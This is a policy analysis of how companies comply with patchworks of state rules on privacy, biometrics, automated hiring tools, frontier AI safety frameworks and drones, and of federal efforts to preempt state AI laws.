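| Situation | Extend the rule to the other four states | Build a separate version | Leave the strict state | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app above | 16 | 10 | 30 | Separate version |
| A product that is expensive to split | 16 | 100 | 30 | Extend |
| A strict state that earns the company little | 16 | 10 | 7 | Leave |

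An AI model might fit the middle row. A developer can show Californians a different notice at little cost, but if a state's rule affected how it trains its model, a separate version could require a second training run.

The cheaper option can also change as more states act. If two of the four laxer states pass the same rule, the company has to follow it there, and extending it to the other two costs $8 million. That is less than the $10 million for a second version, so the company switches to a single product, which follows the rule even in the two states that haven't passed it.

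A company can also ignore the rule, wholly or in part. The expected cost is the likely penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, which is sometimes far less than the cost of any lawful option. Lowest-common-denominator compliance means meeting only the requirements that all of the company's markets share, or only those that are enforced.

### The California effect and the Brussels effect

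The political scientist David Vogel named the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. His main example was car emissions. Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 tightened the national limits to roughly California's level. Vogel thought the effect depended on a strict government with a large market, close trade ties, and companies that stood to gain from stricter rules. German carmakers already built cleaner cars for American buyers, so they supported stricter limits in Europe, while French and Italian makers of small cars opposed them.

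The same example shows that companies do not always apply a strict state rule nationwide. For years, carmakers sold one version of many models in California and another in the other 49 states. California's strict standard spread largely because other governments adopted it.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a similar effect for the European Union in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She set out five conditions under which companies follow one government's rules worldwide:

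- The government controls access to a large market, which makes leaving expensive.
- It has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, which makes ignoring them expensive.
- It prefers stricter rules than other governments do. Otherwise there is nothing to extend.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
- The company cannot cheaply divide its product or conduct between markets.

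Bradford adds that companies that have already changed their conduct everywhere may lobby their home governments to adopt the same rule, so that local competitors bear the cost too.

Companies responded to the GDPR in all three lawful ways when it took effect in May 2018. Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America off contracts with its Irish company, which put them outside the regulation. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune blocked European readers. Companies can usually tell which country an account holder lives in, so they can fairly easily offer different privacy rights in different countries. Their responses depended a great deal on what each company earned from the data.

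### California's privacy rights outside California

In November 2019, weeks before California's privacy law took effect, Microsoft announced that it would honor the law's core rights throughout the United States. This probably cost Microsoft little because it had already built the tools for the GDPR. It also earns most of its money from software and cloud services, so it had less to lose than an advertising company if customers opted out of the sale of their data. Other companies have kept a separate section for Californians in their privacy notices and given some rights only to Californians.

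Even in California, companies did not always make the rights easy to use. The law requires a company that sells personal data to put a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on its homepage. In 2020 Consumer Reports asked 543 Californians to send opt-out requests to 214 data brokers, with three people testing most of the sites. On 42.5 percent of the sites, at least one tester could not find the link, and on 12.6 percent none of the three could. Some of these sites may have complied with the law, because a broker that did not sell Californians' data did not need a link.

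Sean O'Connor, Eleanor Birrell and colleagues examined the 500 most popular American websites in July 2020 and again in January 2021. Most sites that offered an opt-out used a link, and many of those links led to forms or to designs that steered people away from opting out. The researchers then tested such designs on 4,357 people and found that they significantly reduced opt-outs, even among people who were uncomfortable with the sale of their data. A company can therefore meet the wording of a strict rule at a fraction of its expected cost. This also makes the rule cheap to extend nationwide, but a right extended in this form protects people less than it appears to.

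### Features that companies withheld from Illinois

Companies seldom leave a state entirely, but several have withheld a feature or product from Illinois because of its biometric privacy law. In January 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for matching selfies with faces in paintings, but the feature did not work in Illinois or Texas. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes its owners' faces, in Illinois. Google's Nest cameras could alert owners to familiar faces in most states, but not in Illinois.

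The potential damages explain why. If 200,000 residents tried a free selfie feature and a court found that the company had negligently broken the law, the company could owe $1,000 to each of them, or $200 million in total, for a feature that earned it almost nothing. Companies could have complied by asking for written consent, but they would have had to build a separate version of a minor feature and could still have been sued over the wording of the consent.

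Companies are more willing to adapt a feature when it matters more. In May 2022 Meta switched off some augmented-reality filters in Illinois and Texas. It maintained that they did not use facial recognition, but said it would bring them back with a request for consent. Texas's attorney general later obtained a $1.4 billion settlement from Meta over face recognition on Facebook. Public enforcement can therefore be as threatening to companies as private lawsuits if a state pursues a case hard enough.

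Illinois's law has also influenced conduct elsewhere. Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide in November 2021, nine months after a judge approved its $650 million settlement in Illinois. The company cited wider public concern and unclear rules, so the settlement was probably only one reason. The link is clearer for Clearview AI, which built a face-search database from photos on the internet. In 2022 it settled a suit under the Illinois law by agreeing not to sell access to the database to most private companies nationwide.

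### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied American attempt to regulate automated decisions. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

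The audit compares how often the tool favors candidates of each sex and of each race or ethnicity. If it advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can comply by publishing it.

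The law covers few tools because the department defined them narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The computer must also have set at least some of the tool's weights or inputs. The staffing firm from the earlier examples, whose manager chose the weights by hand, would fall outside the law. If the firm switched to software that learned its weights from past hires, the law would apply, because nobody reads the résumés below the top twenty. If the recruiter then read every résumé and gave the score no more weight than experience or education, the law would no longer apply.

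*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, covers the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
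|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers do not conclude that the rest broke the law, because an employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might send its notices by email. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call null compliance. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

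Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This was an unusual kind of withdrawal because the company kept hiring in the city without the software.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favorable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. Before the students began their search, one employer removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the pattern fits the auditors' accounts.

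Employers also have a financial incentive not to publish an audit with a bad ratio. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. If an employer had a one in twenty chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be about $27,000. Publishing the audit could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case worth far more. Enforcement also depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of none to the city at the time.

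DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, and that applicants often did not know a tool had screened them.

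The city agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 the New York City Council also passed *Local Law 25*, which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Better enforcement could increase the number of audits, but it would not change the definition, so a careful employer could still arrange its hiring process to fall outside it.

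The law has had some influence beyond the employers it regulates. Five of the 19 audits that Wright and colleagues found in a pilot search came from software vendors, which have no duties under the law. One vendor may serve hundreds of employers across the country, so an audit helps it sell its product everywhere. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had collected 116 published audits by November 2024, which is very few for a city with well over 100,000 employers, although most small ones probably use no such tool.

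### One safety framework for every state

The frontier AI laws leave companies much less to vary by state. A developer's safety framework covers a model it offers in every state, and anyone can read the framework once it is published. Many companies had written such documents before any state required one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025, the first in September 2023.

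California's SB 53 made a published framework compulsory for large developers in January 2026. Four of them have taken somewhat different approaches.

| Company | Document | What the company wrote it for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice |
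| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025, revised June 2026 | SB 53 at first; the revision follows the European code's terms |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, second version | Its frontier AI as a whole |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each describe one set of tests and safeguards for their frontier models, with no separate set for Californians. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also company-wide and includes steps that match duties in SB 53, such as sending authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's announcement about SB 53 in a footnote, so the companies are evidently reading one another's compliance documents as well as the laws.

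The documents suggest at least as much influence from European rules as from California's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "harmful manipulation," such as using a model for election interference, which is a risk category in the European code but not in SB 53. xAI (2025) stated that its December framework complied with California's law and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full. The revised version (xAI 2026) names no state law, takes its four risk categories from the European code and commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year. A company that has to satisfy both governments can save effort by starting from the broader European list.

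OpenAI uses the same testing for California and Europe, but does some extra paperwork and follow-up only for the jurisdiction whose rules call for it. It promises to draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow the framework, but only for the purposes of the European code. It also promises to update a model's safety report when the basis for accepting the risks has weakened, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. Its American company is responsible for compliance in California and its Irish company for compliance in Europe.

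Anthropic and OpenAI have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it, and OpenAI (2026) does the same with its Preparedness Framework. The separation lets a company change its voluntary policy without rewriting the document that California enforces. It also gives the company a reason to put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

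The legal risk is uncertain in any case, since it is unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A regulator would also find it harder to show that a company had broken a vague promise than a numerical one. In December 2025 xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model, which had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The June 2026 version contains neither limit, though the company may have had other reasons for the change, such as the move to the European code's format.

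The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar weakness more widely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The companies use one framework everywhere, but they were already doing much of what it describes, so extending it took little extra effort and California is only partly responsible.

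The Illinois audit will be a better test of Dunne's forecast that many developers will meet the strictest common standard everywhere. The forecast is probably right about the audit, because a developer with one framework cannot have only the Illinois part of it audited. Residents of other states will also be able to read the published summary. Illinois does not require the developer to accept the auditor's recommendations, and it may not do so.

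### What a patchwork costs

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that fifty separate state privacy laws could cost businesses outside each state between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. Small businesses would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of this. Over ten years the total would pass $1 trillion.

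This figure assumes that every state passes a privacy law, and it builds on ITIF's earlier estimate for a strict national law, which counted lost productivity and less effective advertising as well as compliance work. By late 2026 only 23 states had general privacy laws, and most had followed Virginia's milder one. The total also depends on how much compliance work a company can reuse from one state to the next, and a company that follows one rule everywhere does most of that work once.

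An estimate prepared for California's attorney general in 2019 put the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy law at up to $55 billion. It assumed $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. At those rates, a ten-person firm would pay $5,000 per employee, and a firm with 5,000 employees would pay $400. The burden on small firms comes mostly from this fixed cost, and a single national law would impose a fixed cost too. The cost of the patchwork of state laws is therefore only the extra cost of complying in each additional state.

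Engine, the startup group, tried to measure that extra cost in 2023. Startups reported spending $100,000 to $300,000 or more on privacy compliance, plus $15,000 to $60,000 for each new state law. These figures come from individual founders and were collected by an organization that wants a national law, but they separate the fixed cost from the cost of differences between states. If the figures are typical, ten more state laws could cost a small company between $150,000 and $600,000.

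People who advise larger companies describe compliance as a smaller problem. In September 2024 Axios quoted Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that most companies could build one compliance operation to cover the differences between state privacy laws. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry group Chamber of Progress, said compliance "isn't too difficult" when states copy one another's model bills. Lamont warned that departures such as Maryland's limits on collecting data could change this.

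Differences between state laws burden companies in ways that do not appear in a compliance budget. Mallinson and colleagues cite research showing that a new company must learn all the rules before it starts, and that places that reduced this variation gained entrepreneurs. Investors may hesitate to fund a product that a company cannot easily expand to other states, and some companies respond by making the product do less. But Mallinson and colleagues also note that varied rules give companies more places to experiment, which can attract investment.

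For AI, the evidence is mostly argument. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, warns in a piece excerpted in beSpacific's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws* that conflicting audit and assessment rules would raise costs and divert money from managing risks to paperwork. Its examples include proposals from New York, Illinois, Colorado and California. Most proposals of this kind have failed or been narrowed. The wording of one state's rule can matter as much as the number of states that have rules. In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions, and CalMatters reported that the agency staff's estimate of the first-year cost fell from $834 million to $143 million.

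Supporters of the frontier laws reply that small firms do not have to pay for compliance. The main duties in the three state laws apply only above the $500 million revenue threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet it. The reply is convincing for these laws, because a startup that builds on another company's model owes nothing under them, and a company with that much revenue can afford to file three sets of incident reports.

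The reply does not work for laws on automated decisions, because they regulate the companies that use the software. Neither New York City's law nor Colorado's 2026 act has a revenue threshold. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally opposes heavy regulation of business, cites New York City's audits combined with Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in hiring as an example of growing complexity for employers. A firm with 40 employees that hires in both places needs to learn both laws, even if it rents the same tool as a large competitor.

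### Which duties companies extend

Companies are most likely to follow the strictest rule everywhere when it governs something they make only once, such as a model or a public document, and when the extra cost is small. Frontier safety frameworks meet both conditions, which is why they are nearly uniform. A rule that stopped a developer from releasing a model would also govern something made only once, but following it nationwide would cost much more. The developer might instead withhold the model only from that state, as Google withheld its selfie feature from Illinois.

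Duties toward individual people are easier to divide by state because a company usually knows where they live. A company might extend one part of Colorado's rules on automated decisions nationwide but not another. Suppose an employer rejects 100,000 applicants a year nationwide, 2,000 of them in Colorado. It can put the same notice about its software on every application form at almost no extra cost. But if one rejected applicant in ten asks for human review and each review costs $25, offering it costs $5,000 a year in Colorado and $250,000 nationwide. Most employers will probably show everyone the notice and offer the review only to Coloradans.

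Lowest-common-denominator compliance is most likely when a company decides for itself whether a rule applies and outsiders cannot check. New York City's law had both weaknesses, and the city's large market did not make up for them. Colorado's act could have the same problem, because an employer may decide that its software did not materially influence a decision, and only the attorney general, who has a small budget, can challenge that. Rejected applicants who never learn that software scored them cannot complain about it, and an employer that expects no complaints has little reason to pay for even the cheapest compliance.

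## Drones: which state and local rules federal law displaced

Companies can choose how to comply with differing state laws only where states have the power to pass them. Congress left states a great deal of room to regulate privacy and self-driving cars, but the FAA has written the safety rules for American airspace since 1958. Under federal law, the U.S. government has "exclusive sovereignty" over that airspace. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a night curfew on jets at the airport in Burbank, California, because many such local rules would have made air traffic hard to control.

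States and cities passed drone laws anyway, and federal law displaced only some of them.

### The first drone laws and the FAA's 2015 guidance

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace, but the agency did not issue general rules for small drones until 2016. According to a volume from the National Academies Press, many states wrote their own laws because they had little federal policy to rely on. In 2013 Florida required police to get a warrant for most drone surveillance, Virginia suspended most police use of drones for two years, and Texas restricted drone photography. Some cities also regulated flight itself. In 2015 Chicago banned flights over private property without the owner's consent.

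About 45 states considered restrictions on drones in 2015, according to the FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2015). The agency's lawyers warned that a "patchwork quilt" of local restrictions could limit its control of flight patterns. They advised states to consult the FAA before limiting altitude or flight paths, banning drones from a city, or requiring safety equipment. They also said states and cities could not require their own registration for drones in navigable airspace without the FAA's approval. States could generally act alone on privacy, trespass, land use and policing, for example by requiring warrants or banning weapons on drones.

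The FAA's 2016 rules, known as Part 107, cover drones under 55 pounds. Pilots must generally fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground, or above a structure if they stay close to it. The pilot or a designated observer must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The agency considered adding a clause on which state laws the rules overrode, but decided the question needed case-by-case analysis, which left it to the courts.

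### Singer v. City of Newton

In December 2016 Newton, a suburb of Boston, passed a drone ordinance to protect its residents' privacy and prevent nuisances. Michael Singer, a Newton resident with an FAA drone pilot's certificate, challenged four of its provisions. A federal district court struck down all four in September 2017.

| What the city required | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners must register every drone with the city clerk | Struck down | The FAA had claimed registration for itself, and Newton had not sought its approval |
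| No flight below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission | Struck down | Together with the rule on city property, it amounted to a ban |
| No flight over city property, at any height, without the city's permission | Struck down | Same, and it reached into navigable airspace |
| No flight beyond the operator's sight | Struck down | It limited how pilots could fly more than the FAA did |
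| No interference with manned aircraft | Left in force | Singer did not challenge it |
| No surveillance or invasion of places where people reasonably expect privacy | Left in force | Singer did not challenge it |

Newton's altitude rule shows how a limited restriction can amount to a ban. The FAA kept most drones below 400 feet, and Newton prohibited flight below 400 feet without the landowner's permission. To fly a mile over houses on lots 60 feet wide, a pilot would have needed permission from about 88 owners. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge Young concluded that the rule thwarted Congress's aim of bringing drones into the national airspace.

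Young did not accept Singer's broader argument that federal law occupied the whole field of drone regulation, since the FAA had said that states could handle matters such as privacy. He relied mainly on conflict preemption, finding that Newton's rules obstructed federal aims. Newton's line-of-sight rule resembled the FAA's, but it did not allow an observer to watch the drone in the pilot's place or recognize FAA waivers. For that rule, Young also cited earlier decisions holding that only the federal government may regulate air safety, which is closer to field preemption.

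The ruling left cities considerable room to regulate drones. Young wrote that Newton could redraft the ordinance to avoid the conflicts. The law firm Kaplan Kirsch read the decision as making local drone rules presumptively enforceable unless they conflict with federal ones. The Daily Journal noted that the court had not decided how low the national airspace extends. The privacy provisions survived only because nobody had challenged them, so the case is weak evidence that a court would uphold them. A district court's decision also does not bind other courts.

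### The line the FAA drew in 2023

At least 44 states passed drone laws between 2013 and 2023, when the FAA replaced its earlier guidance with *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023). In a footnote, the agency's lawyers rejected the view that their 2015 advice to consult the FAA meant states could share in regulating drone safety. They wrote that states may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace at any altitude, even by copying FAA rules into state law. Federal vehicle safety law, by contrast, lets states keep standards identical to the federal ones.

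Outside those two subjects, states can regulate drones if their rules do not conflict with FAA rules or impair drones' reasonable use of the airspace. The table gives some of the agency's examples.

| Subject | Federal law probably overrides | States can probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A ban on flights over an entire city | A ban on voyeurism; low-altitude limits over parks or schools |
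| Security | A ban over a broad range of facilities | Low-altitude limits over certain critical sites, if drones can cross higher up |
| Pilots and equipment | State pilot licenses, required safety training or geofencing | Rules on where an operator may stand |
| Land | Sale or lease of air rights for drones above roads | Zoning of takeoff and landing sites |
| Police | State air traffic control for drones | Warrant requirements for surveillance |

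The FAA generally advises states and cities to regulate what people do with drones rather than where drones fly. For example, a law against filming through a bedroom window applies whether the camera is on a drone or a ladder, and it does not close any airspace.

Commercial operators have additional protection under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from passing laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of air carriers with federal authority to carry goods between states. A state rule could therefore bind a hobbyist but not a delivery company.

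The boundary between permitted and displaced rules has also moved. In 2015 the FAA opposed any additional registration without its approval, and Young deferred to that position when he struck down Newton's registration rule. The 2023 guidance accepts state registration that is purely administrative and does not regulate safety or airspace, so Newton might now be able to keep a simple list of drone owners. Most of the boundary exists only in guidance, which the FAA can change without a new regulation and courts do not have to follow.

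### Texas's restrictions on photography and flight

Texas's 2013 law makes it a crime to use a drone to photograph a person or private property with intent to conduct surveillance. It has at least 21 exemptions, including ones for police, academic research, people on public property and anyone who has the subject's consent, but none for the press. Related provisions prohibit flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries and power plants.

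Two journalists' organizations and a reporter sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment and that federal aviation law overrode its flight restrictions. The district court rejected the preemption argument in 2020 but struck down the law on constitutional grounds in 2022. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the state in October 2023 and replaced its opinion in January 2024.

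In the replacement opinion in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, Judge Willett (2024) held that the photography provisions were a justified protection of privacy. On preemption, he reasoned that courts should hesitate to infer that Congress excluded the states from a subject, particularly when state laws protect public safety. He also pointed out that the FAA had declined to put a preemption clause in its 2016 rules, and he relied on the agency's new guidance, which gives low-altitude limits over certain critical infrastructure as an example of a state law that would probably survive preemption.

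The law firm Wiley called this a misreading of the guidance in *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments Against Texas Drone Laws*. The objection has some force because the FAA's example also required that drones be able to cross at higher altitudes, and most drones may not legally fly above 400 feet. Willett wrote that the agency had never pursued national uniformity in drone regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's warning about a patchwork quilt.

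The decision to uphold the Texas law is easier to defend than its reasoning. Texas exempts commercial operators who follow FAA rules from the restrictions on infrastructure and sports venues, so a delivery drone can still fly over those sites. The exemption no longer appears to cover prisons, so the case for upholding the law is weaker there.

Newton and Texas both used a 400-foot limit, but Newton's rules covered the whole city, while Texas's cover particular sites. That difference fits the FAA's test, which considers how much a law impairs use of the airspace. Young also started from the view that aviation is traditionally a federal subject, while Willett started from the view that protecting residents is traditionally a state one. A state law on flights near schools or hospitals could therefore survive in one court and fail in another. Willett also left open the possibility that people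 Texas prosecutes could challenge the law.

### Who controls the air above a backyard

Neither case decided how much of the air above a house belongs to its owner. The Supreme Court addressed the question in 1946, in *United States v. Causby*, after military planes passed 83 feet above a North Carolina chicken farm and ruined the business. The court said landowners control the "immediate reaches" above their land, but it did not set a height. It also said that flights amount to taking the property if they are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with its use.

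GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal study by Congress's audit agency, describes two tests that courts could apply to trespass by drones. The traditional rule for people and objects treats any unauthorized entry as trespass, even if it does no harm. The rule for aircraft requires the flight to enter the immediate reaches of the airspace above the land and substantially interfere with the owner's use of it. If a quiet drone hovered 40 feet above a yard for one minute, the owner would win under the traditional rule but probably lose under the aircraft rule, because the drone would barely interfere with use of the yard.

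The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint to write model laws, tried to settle the question. Its drafting committee began work in late 2017 and published nine drafts. The first four made most flights below 100 or 200 feet a trespass unless the landowner consented. Supporters thought a fixed height would give both sides a clear rule and protect landowners' right to keep others off their property. Nevada and Oregon had already chosen higher thresholds of 250 and 400 feet.

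Drone companies objected that the rule would divide the sky among millions of owners, and the FAA and the Department of Transportation opposed it too. *Game of Drones* (2019), also from Wiley, describes how the committee then switched to the aircraft test, under which courts would consider factors such as a flight's height, duration and purpose. A coalition including the Chamber of Commerce supported the new draft, but property-rights advocates wanted something like a presumption of trespass whenever a drone flew below the highest structure on a property.

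The commission was due to vote on the draft in July 2019 but withdrew it, reportedly because of disagreements over property rights in airspace, and suspended the project in January 2020. By contrast, 23 states enacted its 1922 model law for manned aircraft, which treated flight as lawful unless it was dangerous or interfered with the use of the land below. That compromise is harder to apply to drones because they do most of their useful work at heights where landowners notice them.

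Without a model law, state trespass rules can continue to differ. The FAA accepts state laws against low flights that substantially interfere with an owner's use of the property, but not laws that impair drones' reasonable use of the airspace. A fixed ban on flights below 200 feet does not clearly fit either description, and no court has settled which applies.

### Federal rules in 2025 and 2026

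The dispute over low flights will matter more if drones start crossing neighborhoods routinely. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo, flying up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Operators currently need waivers or special certificates for most such flights.

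The FAA's final Part 108 rule is due on December 7, 2026. It had been under White House review since July and was still unfinished on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). One unresolved issue is a proposal that would sometimes require manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. A single agency can write one national rule, but finishing it can take years.

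States also acted during a similar delay in federal rules on drones near critical infrastructure. In 2016 Congress ordered the FAA to let the owners of certain sites request drone restrictions, but the agency did not propose a system until May 2026. By then 25 states had passed their own laws on the subject, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site.

Under the proposal, known as Part 74, the owner of a refinery or state prison would apply to the FAA and show why the site needed protection. The FAA would publish each request for comment and make the final decision (FAA, 2026). According to *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026), a standard restriction would generally cover the airspace over the owner's land up to 400 feet. Approved operators could still cross it quickly after notifying the site. In Texas, by contrast, the legislature protected whole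 categories of sites at once.

Federal and state restrictions could conflict over prisons. If a Texas prison obtained a federal restriction, a licensed commercial drone pilot could fly through the restricted airspace after giving notice but might still commit a state crime. One commenter quoted by DroneXL wants the FAA to add a clause expressly overriding state restrictions. The main drone trade group, AUVSI, has called for a single national standard. New York's attorney general asked for more time to comment, and the FAA extended the deadline to August 5. Unless the final rule addresses the 25 state laws directly, courts will probably have to decide one at a time whether federal law overrides them.

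Federal law has given the states more power to stop dangerous drones. In 2023 only four federal departments had special legal authority to detect and disable drones, and local police who jammed one risked breaking federal law. In December 2025 Congress extended that authority to trained state and local police and prison officers. Law360's *How New Counter-Drone Rule Will Reshape Event Security* describes the interim rule that followed in 2026 as one of the most structured frameworks yet for dealing with unauthorized drones. State and local governments still cannot write flight rules.

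### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some current federal proposals would let only the federal government regulate how AI models are built, but would leave many rules on their use to the states. Drone law has a similar division between rules on flight and rules on what people do with drones. A state could punish someone for using a chatbot to commit fraud, as it can punish someone for using a drone for voyeurism, without regulating the technology itself.

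The comparison between drones and AI models fails first because no federal agency has a mandate over AI models like the FAA's over drones. The FAA can override state safety rules because Congress gave it the job of setting safety rules, and it certifies pilots, investigates violations and fines offenders. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies build AI models but did not create a similar agency, it would remove the state rules on safety frameworks and incident reports without replacing them.

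Uniform rules also matter for different reasons in aviation and AI. An aircraft can cross several cities in minutes, so contradictory rules on altitude or right of way could cause a collision. An AI developer that must report an incident to two states by different deadlines has more paperwork, but its model is no more dangerous as a result. The argument for a single AI rule therefore rests mostly on cost, and on the fact that one state's rule can affect users everywhere. These are serious reasons, but they are not safety arguments like the one the FAA could make against local flight rules.

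Building a model is also harder to separate from using it than flight is from conduct. Suppose a state bans hiring software that unintentionally disadvantages older applicants, and an employer's tool does so because of its training data. The state has regulated a use, but the developer may have to retrain the model to keep its customers in that state. Drone law has a similar problem when a privacy rule closes airspace, and the FAA handles it by asking how much the rule impairs flight. There is no equivalent test for AI and no agency to apply one.

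Finally, a federal AI law modeled on the drone division could override the state rules that have converged the most and leave much of the patchwork that companies complain about. In aviation, federal law overrides state rules where differences are most dangerous. In AI, the same division would mainly displace the frontier laws, which already share most of their text across California, New York and Illinois. It would leave in place many of the laws on automated decisions, which differ far more and cover many more businesses.

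## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A court struck down Newton's drone ordinance because Congress had given the FAA power over the airspace decades earlier. No federal agency has comparable power over AI. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have tried to override them through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and a proposed agency statement. Two House members from different parties have also written a bill that would replace some state laws with federal rules. By December 2026, none of these efforts had produced a statute.

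### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that facilitated AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would probably have blocked Colorado's 2024 act and New York City's hiring-tool law, and the bill offered no federal rules to replace them.

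The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions unrelated to federal spending or revenue. To fit the procedure, Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, turned the ban into a condition on new broadband money. This weakened it, since a state could refuse the money and keep its laws. Seventeen Republican governors still asked Senate leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and on imitations of people's voices and faces, then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

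Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, and the House had recently passed a bill containing the ten-year version. The episode still suggests that a ban without accompanying federal rules could not unite Republicans, because many of them govern or represent states with their own AI laws.

House Republican leaders tried again that November, with President Trump's support. They wanted to put preemption into the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts provisions that could not pass alone. State legislators and attorneys general from both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

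### What the executive order can do

The order gave instructions to federal agencies, so its effect on the states depends on powers that those agencies already have.

| Instrument | What it can do | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department | Sue states or join private lawsuits | A court must find that the state law violates the Constitution or a federal law |
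| Commerce Department review | List "onerous" state laws | The list has no legal force of its own |
| Broadband funding condition | Withhold some federal money from states on the list | The department can add only conditions that Congress has allowed |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | The standard must fall within the agency's power over communications |
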